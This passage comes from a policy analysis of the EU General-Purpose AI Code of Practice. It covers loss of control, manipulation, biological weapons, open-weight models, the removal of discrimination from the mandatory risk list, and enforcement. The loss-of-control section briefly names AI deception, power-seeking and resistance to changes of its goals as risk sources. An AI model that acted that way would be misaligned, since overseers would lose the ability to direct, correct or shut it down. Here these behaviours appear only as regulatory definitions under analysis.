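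| Final text, July 2025 | Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The same as in December except "deceive", and none in the definition of the risk |

The old name had returned by the third draft of March 2025. The drafters did not explain either change in the December draft or the final chapter. "Human oversight" is a familiar term in the AI Act, which requires it for high-risk AI systems, and it sounds less like science fiction. It is also broader, because people can fail to oversee a system that offers no resistance if they don't pay attention.

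This difference resembles one in the 2025 edition, which separates active loss of control, where an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, where people hand over decisions and stop checking them. Most of the causes in the final Code, such as deception and resistance to having goals changed, are of the active kind. The return to the old name may therefore reflect the Report's distinction, but the drafters had already used that name in November, before the 2025 edition came out.

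The Report's 2025 edition defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The Code's definition does not require that there be no clear path to regaining control. If a developer temporarily could not shut down a model reliably, that could fit the Code's definition but not the Report's. The experts in the Report who considered loss of control implausible were therefore judging a more extreme event than the one companies must assess, and some of them could accept that the Code's version is plausible without changing their minds. A company that cites their scepticism in its own assessment would be relying on a judgement about the Report's narrower definition.

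The quotation marks seem to let the drafters use words like "power-seeking" without implying that a model has wishes. In December they added the marks to "deceive", but in the final text they instead defined deception by its effects on others, which makes the marks unnecessary. They did not define power-seeking, which is in quotation marks in the list of risk sources but not in the definition of loss of control on the next page. This inconsistency probably has no legal effect, since both passages are about behaviour that a company can observe, but it suggests that the drafters never fully agreed on how to write about models that act as if they had goals.

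The 2026 edition of the Report still says that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but that they are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Governments have meanwhile paid more attention to the risk. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* notes that by November 2025 loss of control also appeared in California's Senate Bill 53, a proposed US federal law and some developers' safety policies. These texts make the Code less unusual in covering this risk, but they are not evidence that the risk is likely.

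The drafters settled that companies must look for signs of this risk, and passed the question of its likelihood on to them.

### Manipulation

Scientists disagree mainly about whether AI's ability to write persuasive text changes much outside the laboratory. The 2025 edition describes experiments in which people found AI-generated text persuasive, but says there was limited evidence on how common and effective real manipulation campaigns are. Some researchers argued that producing content was never the main obstacle for propagandists, because they still have to get people to see it.

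The first draft defined the risk largely by its effects on society, such as election interference and loss of trust in the media. Developers cannot measure these effects before release, and researchers often cannot measure them afterwards. The final definition still mentions democratic processes, but it focuses mainly on how much a model adds to someone's ability to persuade or deceive people. A company can test this by asking volunteers for their opinions before and after they talk to the model.

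The new wording makes the duty more practical. Even so, a test of this kind can show that a model persuades volunteers who have agreed to read what it writes, but not that a foreign government could reach millions of voters with it or that they would listen. Measure 3.5 of the Code, on monitoring after release, partly addresses this gap by suggesting watching social media and public forums for patterns of use. But this evidence comes late, and a developer sees only part of what people do with its model.

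Research since then has strengthened the evidence on persuasion. The 2026 edition reports that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments, and that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not widespread. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters more for the Code because donating is an action, and the definition covers distorted behaviour as well as beliefs. But persuading someone to donate is not necessarily manipulation, and the study does not show what happens when rival campaigns use the same tools on the same voters.

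A developer would now find it hard to argue that advanced models have no meaningful ability to persuade. Given this later evidence, the drafters were right to make companies test for it. They chose a definition that does not depend on settling the dispute about effects on society, but a company still has to decide how much persuasive ability is too much.

### Biological weapons

Researchers agree that models contain a great deal of knowledge about biology. They disagree about whether this would help an untrained person make a weapon, since laboratory work also takes practical skill, equipment and materials.

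The interim edition found no clear evidence that the models of early 2024 helped malicious actors obtain dangerous pathogens more easily than the internet did. The 2025 edition, however, reported that new models could write technical instructions for making pathogens and toxins, and that these instructions were better than plans written by experts with a PhD, although it remained uncertain how useful they would be to novices.

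In December the drafters specified that the CBRN risk includes "significantly" lowering the barriers for malicious actors, and they kept the word in the final text. The word excludes trivial help, but like recital 110, the definition leaves open how much help counts, for whom and compared with what. The answers can change the result of a risk assessment, because a model may be of little use to an expert and of great use to a student, or the other way round.

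One suitable method is the "human uplift study", which Measure 3.2 of the Code lists among its examples of evaluation methods. In these studies, people attempt a task with and without a model. Hong and colleagues published a large one in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from genetic material.

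The models made no significant difference to the main result. In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

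Two developers could draw opposite conclusions from this trial without misreading it. One could argue that its model does not significantly lower the barriers to biological weapons, while the other could point to the upper end of the range, add a safety margin and conclude that its model does. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weaker evidence about newer ones. The 2026 edition reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. They acted without proof of harm, much as recital (g) recommends.

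The drafters also recognised that excessive caution can do harm. In December they noted beneath the CBRN entry that it was without prejudice to legitimate research. In the final text, recital (f) gives reducing biological risks without unduly limiting useful medical capabilities as an example of good safety work. But the drafters left open how much help is too much. This is harder to defend than leaving open the likelihood of losing control, because researchers already had a method for measuring help to novices. The drafters could at least have named a standard comparison.

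### Openly released models

Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Researchers disagree about how much risk this adds. The 2025 edition, unlike the interim edition, has a separate section on the subject. It explains that a developer cannot take back weights once people have copied them, and that users can remove the safeguards. It also describes the benefits, including independent research and easier access for small companies. It presents the central question as "marginal risk", meaning how much danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools.

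The drafters did not prohibit open release or write separate rules for it. They listed release strategies and the removal of guardrails by attackers among the sources of risk. Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must be robust enough for how the company distributes its model, even against people who retrain it to misbehave. This is demanding for open models, because anyone with the weights can try this retraining without the developer noticing. In practice, a company may have to show that its model would be acceptable even without most of its safeguards.

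The Code is clearer about theft. Commitment 6 requires companies to protect their models from theft and leaks. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is marginal-risk reasoning, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The duty also ends once a company publishes the model's weights, because they can no longer be stolen.

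The exemption makes sense, but it has three weaknesses:

1. The drafters did not say how to compare capabilities. A model could be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at designing viruses. Elsewhere, when the Code allows a company to rely on an earlier assessment of a similar model, it requires a comparison for each risk separately. The exemption contains no such condition.
2. One company's decision can lower the security duties of all the others. When a developer publishes a stronger model, every weaker model becomes exempt, whether or not the release was wise.
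3. The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for all models with systemic risk and makes no exception for weaker ones. A company that relies on the exemption is therefore assuming that very little protection can be adequate.

According to the 2026 edition, the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap lasts, a leading model would lose its protection under Commitment 6 within about a year of release. The rest of the chapter would still apply to it, including the duty to assess the four compulsory risks.

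This is the only one of the four disputes in which the drafters settled a substantial part of the question themselves. Their reasoning matches the Report's better here than elsewhere, and recital 110 contains nothing like the exemption. But researchers and companies had been using marginal risk to argue about open models since at least early 2024, so the drafters could have reached this reasoning without the Report. They left the larger question, whether a particular model is safe to publish, to the company that wants to publish it.

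### The objection that speculative risks became compulsory

Hugging Face, a company that runs a large platform for sharing AI models, objected to the list of risks during the consultation. In its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), it argued that the drafters had favoured "remote and speculative risks" over more likely ones. It called loss of control speculative, with no clear definition or explanation of how it would happen. It also cited research suggesting that CBRN risks remained remote, and said that manipulation depends too much on context for anyone to evaluate it meaningfully by testing a model alone.

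Hugging Face was more worried about accidents caused by careless use of AI on a very large scale. It compared them to the worldwide computer outage in 2024 that followed a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike. AI-generated code could cause something similar if businesses used it in critical systems without checking it enough. Hugging Face wanted the drafters to start from harms with good evidence and to have independent researchers study them. It suspected that the Code's list of risks came from the safety policies of a few large developers, who would naturally accept duties they had already chosen.

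A week later, the second draft partly addressed these criticisms. Hugging Face had said that the automation of AI research was not a risk in itself. The drafters stopped treating it as a separate risk and clarified that capabilities in general are not risks in themselves. They may have made these changes for other reasons, since they had hundreds of comments on the first draft. They kept all three risks that Hugging Face considered the most speculative.

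Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) repeated the objection in March. It now considered cyber offence the only compulsory risk concrete enough to measure. It described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and criticised the studies that the drafters had cited in a list of frequently asked questions. It said that commercial developers had done most of this work and had described their models too much as if they were people. It also quoted a study which found that current models posed no immediate biological risk. But the same sentence of that study says that researchers need better ways to understand how future models could increase the risk, which is a reason to keep assessing it.

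Hugging Face has an interest in lighter rules, since many of the developers on its platform are small and publish their models openly. Its most important argument, which does not depend on that interest, is that a company cannot prove it has been careful when scientists disagree on how to assess a risk. A large company can still produce a long report that looks convincing, but a small one that relies on shared, published methods has none to use. The drafters expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but Hugging Face doubted this because small teams were increasingly building models close to the frontier.

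The drafters' texts suggest responding to scientific disagreement about a risk according to how severe the harm would be. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity, so a very unlikely harm can still be a large risk. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €100 billion is an expected loss of €100 million, twenty times the €5 million expected loss from a 50% chance of losing €10 million. All three drafts accordingly proposed stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm".

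They also suggest a reply based on irreversibility, one of the considerations in the second draft. Regulators often learn from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators find the fault and airlines correct it. This does not work if the first accident is a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off. In such cases, enough evidence to satisfy everybody may come too late.

These replies justify paying attention to unlikely disasters, but they have limits. In the example, if some experts put the probability of the €100 billion loss at one in ten million, the expected loss falls to €10,000, and the first risk is far larger. Severity cannot settle a dispute in which experts' estimates differ this much. It also does not answer the argument about proof, because a company still needs an accepted way to show that its model will not cause an event, however terrible that event would be. The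 rule on capability tiers is the drafters' best answer to the problem of proof, because a company can measure what a model can do without knowing how likely a disaster is. But each company chooses its own tiers, so the rule does not create the shared scientific standard that Hugging Face wanted.

Hugging Face proposed, as a compromise, moving the disputed risks to the optional list at least until the next review of the Code in two years. Under the third draft, companies would still have had to assess an optional risk if they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose it. But a company that regards loss of control as science fiction would not foresee that risk, so it would not test for it or produce the evidence that could prove it wrong. This is a good reason to make at least a basic assessment compulsory.

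Other participants wanted the Code to list more risks. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) suggested that the Code could mislead developers by including loss of control while leaving out other risks.

The drafters put all four compulsory risks under the same rules and left any difference in scrutiny to the companies. They could instead have graded the risks by the strength of the evidence, for example by requiring full testing for cyber offence from the start but only a basic check for loss of control, with more to follow if a model showed warning signs. The Report would have been the obvious source for such a ranking, because it describes what researchers know about each risk and how far they agree. The uniform treatment is fairly good evidence that the drafters did not base the list on the Report's account of the science, even if they had read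 it and agreed with much of it.

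## Why discrimination left the mandatory list

Researchers have documented discrimination by AI models far better than any loss of control over them, yet companies must always assess loss of control and may conclude that discrimination needs no full assessment. The drafters required companies to assess discrimination in the first two drafts, then took it off the mandatory list in the third, in March 2025. Two months earlier, the 2025 edition of the Report had described biased outputs as a well-established harm. If the drafters had based the list on the strength of the evidence, they would have kept discrimination on it.

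### Discrimination in the four versions

The first draft's entry covered large-scale, illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies, according to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wanted the drafters to delete "large-scale" and "illegal". CDT (2024) argued that "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect small minorities, whom the right to non-discrimination exists to protect. It considered "illegal" too narrow because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to AI. The dispute at that stage was about how broad the entry should be, not whether it belonged on the list.

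| Version | Place of discrimination | What a company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six listed risks | Assess it |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five compulsory risks | Assess it |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional list | Consider it if reasonably foreseeable, and assess it in full only if specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final text, July 2025 | Example in Appendix 1.1, source of risk in Appendix 1.3.2 | Consider it when listing possible risks, and assess it in full if it qualifies as systemic |

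Large-scale discrimination was still one of the five compulsory risks in the second draft, and became optional in the third, in March. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, also place the change in the third draft. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for a Brussels think tank, write that the second draft had already made it optional. The confusion may come from that draft's separate list of additional risks, which covered other fundamental rights.

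The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required risk tiers only for the compulsory risks, so a company no longer had to define a level of discrimination that it would consider unacceptable. External assessors had to examine only the risks that the company had selected. The drafters stated in the preamble that gaps in the Code do not release companies from their duty to assess systemic risks, but that duty covers discrimination only if it counts as a systemic risk, which was disputed.

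In July the drafters dropped the optional label. The final text, as Zacherl reproduces it, tells companies to draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, and names "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of risk. The definition of harmful manipulation also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics. Under Measure 9.3, a company has 15 days to report a serious incident in which its model led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It may therefore have to report discrimination that it was not required to test for in full.

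Readers disagree about how much the drafters restored. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the consultations, welcomes a text that no longer treats fundamental rights as secondary. *EU's general purpose AI code*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, says the list of specified risks "continues to exclude fundamental rights". Each correctly describes part of the final text. Every company must now consider discrimination, but it can stop there if it decides that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Companies cannot set aside the four specified risks in this way.

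### What the Report says about bias

Both the interim and the 2025 editions have a section on bias. *Civil society's urgent warning* quotes a passage in which the 2025 edition lists outputs "biased against certain groups of people or certain opinions" among harms that are already well established. The 2025 edition adds that evidence published since the interim edition had revealed subtler forms of discrimination. The published evidence was thus growing at about the time the drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory list.

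Discrimination can also take subtler forms, such as prejudice against a dialect. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites a study which found that larger language models can understand African American English better than smaller ones and still be more prejudiced against it. Such a model might rate a job applicant lower for writing in that dialect, even if it never insults Black Americans.

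The 2026 edition, with its narrower scope, has no heading for bias. Bengio and colleagues did not cite weaker evidence of bias as a reason for leaving it out. Although this edition came after the Code, it shows that scientists can accept the evidence on discrimination and still omit the topic from a document about frontier risks. The Code's drafters may have done the same.

CDT also used the 2025 edition to argue that the third draft departed from an international consensus, because the Report recognises privacy and environmental harms as "systemic risks". But CDT confuses the Report's category with the legal term in the Act. The argument would not work for discrimination in any case, because the Report classes bias as a malfunction rather than a systemic risk. The Report is good evidence that AI models discriminate, but it does not settle whether discrimination is a systemic risk under the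 Act.

### The drafters' reasons

The drafters gave their reasons in the third draft and the Explainer that accompanied it. Their critics quote or paraphrase four of them:

- Systemic risks must result from high-impact capabilities, and the drafters did not think this was generally true of risks to fundamental rights.
- These risks arise more clearly in finished AI systems than in the underlying models, so the companies that build the systems are better placed to deal with them.
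- Other laws address them better, including the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.
- Companies can comply more easily if the Code builds on safety frameworks that many of them already use.

The drafters might have put some of these points more persuasively than their opponents do. Still, the disagreement was mainly about law and about who should do the work. None of the four points is that discrimination is rare or poorly documented, and CDT acknowledges that the third draft described the optional risks as serious.

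### Whether discrimination is specific to high-impact capabilities

Discrimination fits badly with the first condition of Article 3(65), that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate, and so can a small language model. Strong evidence can even count against classifying a risk as systemic, because researchers have had the most time to document harms that older and weaker models also cause.

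The European Commission repeats the condition in its questions and answers on the final Code. In their statement on the final chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters call the condition the core component of systemic risk. They were explaining why the chapter should cover few companies, but the same reading of the law also supports their decision to move discrimination off the mandatory list.

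The people who had negotiated the Act rejected this reading. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the responsible Commission vice-president that lawmakers had never intended to make assessing risks to fundamental rights voluntary. The signatories were seven current or former members of the European Parliament, from four political groups, and the former Spanish minister who had led the talks for the Council. They accused the drafters of confusing which models the rules cover with which risks the providers of those models must assess. In their view, capabilities matter only for deciding which models are covered. They also argued that a code of practice cannot narrow a law, because EU case law reserves essential rules for the legislature.

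Their account does not fit the wording of Article 3(65). They quote the part of the definition that mentions fundamental rights but leave out the condition about high-impact capabilities, which applies to the risk, not the model. Their memory of what they intended deserves some weight, but their letter is not part of the law, and they wrote it more than a year after the political agreement.

The structure of the Act provides a strong argument against a strict reading of Article 3(65). Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model because of its impact, for example its number of users, even if its capabilities are not at the frontier. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By the company's account, R1 fell below the Act's compute threshold, but the AI Office could still designate it. On the strict reading, the provider of such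 a model might have no systemic risks to assess, which would make the designation pointless.

#### The argument from recital 110

CDT and the other critics also rely on recital 110, which lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues say lawmakers took this list "intentionally and almost entirely" from the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct. Their co-author Laura Caroli worked on the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, so this is close to first-hand confirmation of what the shared wording suggests. If lawmakers chose the list deliberately, they presumably thought discrimination could be a systemic risk. Reading the definition to always exclude discrimination would make its inclusion in the recital meaningless.

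However, the recital does not show that discrimination must be on the compulsory list. It says that models "could pose" such risks, and the drafters also left off other risks it names, including major accidents and harm to privacy. The G7 text also has no condition about high-impact capabilities. Lawmakers thus combined a narrow definition with a broad list written for another purpose. Where the two conflict, the definition prevails because it is in an article rather than a recital. The final text is a defensible compromise on this point because it keeps discrimination as an example and leaves its status to a case-by-case assessment.

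#### The argument from research on larger models

CDT's best reply accepts the drafters' condition and tries to meet it. If prejudice against a dialect can grow as models get larger, some of the risk comes from the same process that makes models more capable. Under the final Code, such a risk is "capability-dependent", but this is only a contributing characteristic of systemic risks. An essential characteristic is being specific to high-impact capabilities, and a risk can grow with capability without being specific to the most capable models.

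The same objection applies to cyber offence, because weaker models can also help with simple attacks. The drafters dealt with it by limiting the entry to large-scale, sophisticated attacks. They could have written a similarly narrow entry for discrimination, such as one covering models that infer people's religion or ethnicity from neutral text and treat them worse in millions of decisions. Article 3(65) therefore allowed the drafters to remove their broad entry on discrimination, but did not require them to leave discrimination off the mandatory list entirely.

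### Whether other laws and companies can deal with it

The argument that others are better placed to deal with discrimination has less support in the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from the "development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. It makes no exception for harms that appear only in a finished product or that another law also covers. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* recognised that companies can often assess a risk best by considering how others might build the model into a system.

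CDT found gaps in each of the laws that the drafters named:

- **The AI Act's rules on systems.** Many systems built on advanced models are not high-risk, so most of these rules do not apply to them. For high-risk systems, the builder has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information.
- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
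- **The Digital Markets Act.** It applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.
- **The GDPR.** CDT assumes that the drafters named it for privacy risks, and points out that regulators are still working out how it applies to AI models.

A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model can test the tool for bias, but it cannot retrain the model or examine the training data. CDT notes that the third draft required model developers to document how they looked for bias in their data, but not to share that documentation with such firms.

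The drafters still have a point, because the harm depends heavily on how people use a model. The same bias may be harmless when a model translates menus and serious when it ranks job applicants, and a developer cannot test every use. This is a reason to divide the work between developers and the firms that use their models, but it does not justify letting developers skip their share.

### Why the change came in March

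The drafters listed discrimination twice and then removed it, although the legal definition did not change between November 2024 and March 2025. Something must have led them to apply the definition more strictly.

The drafters may have dropped discrimination to match what companies already did. The civil society groups say that only one of the company frameworks cited in the Explainer seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta and Google left out bias and discrimination. Among the frameworks the groups list, Cohere's and xAI's date from February 2025, between the second and third drafts. But the drafters did not simply copy companies' lists, since they kept harmful manipulation after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category.

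Political pressure may also explain the change. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues believe that the drafting process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". They report that somebody at a workshop in late March spoke of reducing the demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop's confidentiality rule prevented them from saying whether the speaker was a drafter. The civil society groups feared that the drafters were under great pressure to win as many signatures as possible. According to Torchio and Goodger, companies repeatedly threatened not to sign and US officials tried to influence the talks. But the news report they cite for the US pressure dates from late April, after discrimination had left the list.

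These accounts are plausible, but they come from critics who were inferring the drafters' motives. The critics were also closely connected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent complaints would be. Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European office, which signed the civil society letter. Her co-author David Evan Harris also signed it. Caroli had worked for ten years for Brando Benifei, the first signatory of the lawmakers' letter.

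No large AI developer appears to have publicly asked for discrimination to be removed from the mandatory list, and no government seems to have taken a public position on the removal. Hugging Face worried in December that the effort required for the listed risks would lead companies to do too little about risks better supported by recent evidence. In March it still objected to the drafters' selection of mandatory risks.

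Industry pressure explains at most part of the final text. ALLAI complains that the last stage of drafting included several closed workshops with model providers, yet the drafters dropped the optional label during that stage. Lawmakers and civil society groups had protested by then, so the drafters were probably responding to pressure from them as well as from the providers.

### The most likely explanation

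The least convincing explanation is that the drafters judged discrimination not severe enough. Discrimination usually happens through many separate decisions, so it ranks below a cyberattack on speed and on how much damage a few people can do. But the total harm can be large. If a model helped screen 10 million job applications and unfairly rejected one in 200, it would harm 50,000 people. The drafters had already published their considerations on speed and asymmetric impact in December, when they kept discrimination on the list. In the second draft, they also told readers to interpret the list in light of both severity and probability, and discrimination is highly probable because it already happens.

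Discrimination's poor fit with the legal definition best explains why the drafters removed it and not one of the other four risks. Legal fit is also the only one of their reported reasons that they made an essential condition in the final appendix. Developers' practice and the wish for companies to sign the code probably explain why the drafters started to apply that condition strictly in March. The evidence cannot fully separate these explanations, because companies' frameworks concentrate on frontier capabilities and so favour much the same risks as the legal definition.

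Scientific findings seem to have had little influence on this decision, although the drafters did not dispute them. Evidence that bias is common does not show that it is specific to the most advanced models. Evidence that discrimination gets worse or takes new forms as models improve would be more relevant, and the 2025 edition's remark about subtler bias pointed in that direction. The reasons that the critics quote do not address that remark. Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to add discrimination to the mandatory list when it reviews the Code, which they expect to happen by 2027 at the latest. Evidence of such changes would help their case more than further proof that models are biased.

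## Use of the assessments in applying the Code

The four compulsory risks have stayed the same since July 2025, but scientific findings can still change how companies test for them and which other risks they add. The Report could therefore matter more for applying the Code than it did for drafting it. The Code allows the Report to be used in several ways, though there is little public evidence that anyone has done so.

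### How new findings reach a company

Measure 2.1 of the Code allows the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and initiatives endorsed by the AI Office to give companies information about further risks. These bodies can send the information directly to a company instead of publishing it, so outsiders may never learn what the company received.

A company can use the Report under Measure 3.1 whether or not the Report has been endorsed. For each systemic risk, the measure requires the company to gather "model-independent information", meaning information from sources other than tests of its own model. The measure lists eight example methods, including literature reviews, expert panels, incident databases and forecasts. The company chooses which methods to use and how thoroughly to apply them, so it could meet the requirement without using the Report.

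If a developer does read the Report, one finding can affect several later steps. Suppose it learns from the 2026 edition that AI-generated text can change beliefs as effectively as human writing. Measure 3.2 requires the developer to use the information it has gathered when designing its tests, so it might compare its model with human writers instead of only checking whether the model agrees to write propaganda. It must then take the information into account when it estimates the risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because the developer reports the results to the AI Office and not to the public, the Report could influence a decision to release a model without any public record of that influence.

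Companies must also keep their safety frameworks at least "state-of-the-art" and, once a model is on the market, reassess them at least every 12 months. The two full editions of the Report came out about a year apart, so a company could check its framework against each new edition. An official could make the same check to challenge a company that still relies on an outdated test.

Changing the compulsory list requires a review of the Code, which the AI Office can start under Article 56. The drafters attached recommendations on such reviews to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In their statement on the final chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they also recommended allowing emergency updates in very rare cases and asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance as the technology develops.

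Guidance from the AI Office may be the easiest way to bring scientific findings into the application of the Code without amending it, because under recital (i) of the chapter signatories must interpret the Code in accordance with that guidance. For example, the AI Office could cite the Report's account of the research to explain how much help to a novice counts as "significantly" lowering the barriers to biological weapons.

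### Endorsed sources and the Scientific Panel

The European Commission does not mention any endorsement of the Report or another source on its main page about the Code. This is weak evidence that no endorsement exists, since the AI Office can contact companies privately.

The Scientific Panel needs no endorsement because Measure 2.1 names it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Commission appointed the Panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, almost eleven months after the Code came out. The Panel advises on evaluation methods and on which models count as having systemic risk. It can also issue "qualified alerts", which are formal warnings to the AI Office about systemic risks. At least 80% of the members must come from countries in the EU, the European Economic Area or the European Free Trade Association, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's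 *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Panel is therefore much more European than the group behind the Report.

Bengio, Samwald, Anderljung and Castets-Renard, who all helped draft the Code, are on the Panel. The European Commission appointed all members in a personal capacity, and these four are a small minority. Still, if the Panel cited a finding from the Report in advice to companies, those companies would have to consider it under Measure 2.1, even without an endorsement. A member could also raise the finding without naming the Report, and nobody outside the Panel could then tell where it came from.

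The Panel has so far organised its work largely around the Code's own categories. At its meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members discussed initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, CBRN, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". Of these topics, only evaluations and socio-technical risks go beyond the Code's four compulsory risks. The term "socio-technical risks" is broad enough to include discrimination, but the Commission did not define it.

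### Documents on applying the Code

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, ran a group of 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to advise on the rules for general-purpose models. One of the resulting studies, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), covers benchmarks, or standard tests. It cites 23 sources, but not the Report. It takes the four compulsory risks from the third draft of the Code, which confirms that the drafters had settled on them by March 2025.

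The study needed evidence on the same kinds of risk that the Report covers. Vanschoren found that tests for cyber offence were fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. His examples for manipulation include an OpenAI test in which one AI system tries to persuade another to transfer money. This test provides little evidence about whether a model can manipulate people, whereas the 2025 edition of the Report describes experiments with people. For loss of control, he cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. These measure autonomy rather than loss of control itself.

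Vanschoren also observes that the Code puts more emphasis on security and misuse, and less on problems such as bias, than most traditional research on AI safety. If he is right, the drafters did not simply adopt the priorities of that research. But his study is mainly about how to decide which models have systemic risk, and he worked from the Code's list without examining how the drafters chose it. The missing citation is evidence only that one adviser worked without the Report, and the AI Office may still use it.

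The signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. Its meeting of 27 March 2026 covered aggregate forecasts and harmful manipulation. Companies may use such forecasts to estimate how soon their models will reach a higher risk tier, and the Report could be one input.

CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the meeting on 17 July, the AI Office explained how companies can use information about the real-world use of their models to assess risks. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in company frameworks. CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* explains that these clauses cover cases in which a company might change its approach to safety because a competitor has released a potentially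 unsafe model. The term has a different meaning in the debate about open models. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Whether a competitor's release justifies such a change is a question more about competition than about science, and the Report would not have settled it.

The table lists seven documents on the application of the Code and whether they mention the Report.

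| Document | Subject | Mention of the Report |
|---|---|---|
| Vanschoren, 2025 | Tests for systemic risks | None, including in the 23 references |
| CADE Project, first summary of the July 2026 meeting | Monitoring, marginal-risk clauses, copyright | None |
| CADE Project, second summary of the same meeting | Same subjects | None |
| European Commission, page on the Code | Chapters and signatories | None |
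| European Commission, June 2026 announcement | Appointment of the Scientific Panel | None |
| European Commission, page on the Scientific Panel | Tasks and members | None |
| European Commission, November 2026 announcement | Meeting of the Scientific Panel | None |

The count is less impressive than it looks, because only the JRC study has a list of references and one would not expect a short announcement to cite a scientific review.

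Other guidance on the Code relies on different kinds of sources. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It combines legal interpretation with good practice from other safety-critical industries. These sources suit a question about how to run a company, where a review of AI research has less to offer.

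Companies' own frameworks would be better evidence, because companies use them to explain how they assess risks. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Such an outline shows that a company wants to be seen to comply, but not which research it used. A framework would be much stronger evidence if it cited a particular finding from the Report to justify a test or a risk tier.

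### The Report's references to the Code

The Code can also influence the Report. The Key Updates of 2025 and the 2026 edition describe the Code as a risk-management practice, which is natural because the Report covers how developers and governments manage risk. But Bengio and colleagues had the finished Code when they wrote the 2026 edition, so later similarities between the two documents are weaker evidence that science shaped the rules.

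The Code can influence the Report even if the Report's writers ignore the Code's list, because the Code affects what research exists. Vanschoren recommends funding new benchmarks for the four compulsory risks. Suppose the EU pays for a benchmark on manipulation, companies use it and researchers publish the results. The next edition of the Report would then have more research on manipulation to cover. Someone comparing that edition with a revised Code might conclude that the Code's drafters had followed the science, when the earlier Code had prompted the research.

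The results of such research could be sound, but risks that companies don't have to test for may receive less attention, so the evidence on them may grow more slowly. Privacy could then look less serious than manipulation in a future edition, partly because companies had to test only for manipulation.

The interim and 2025 editions are therefore better evidence of what the drafters took from the Report. The best evidence of later influence would be AI Office guidance that cites a finding first published in the Report.

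### Enforcement since August 2026

Meta and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories to the Code, although the Act applies to any company that offers a covered model in the EU.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

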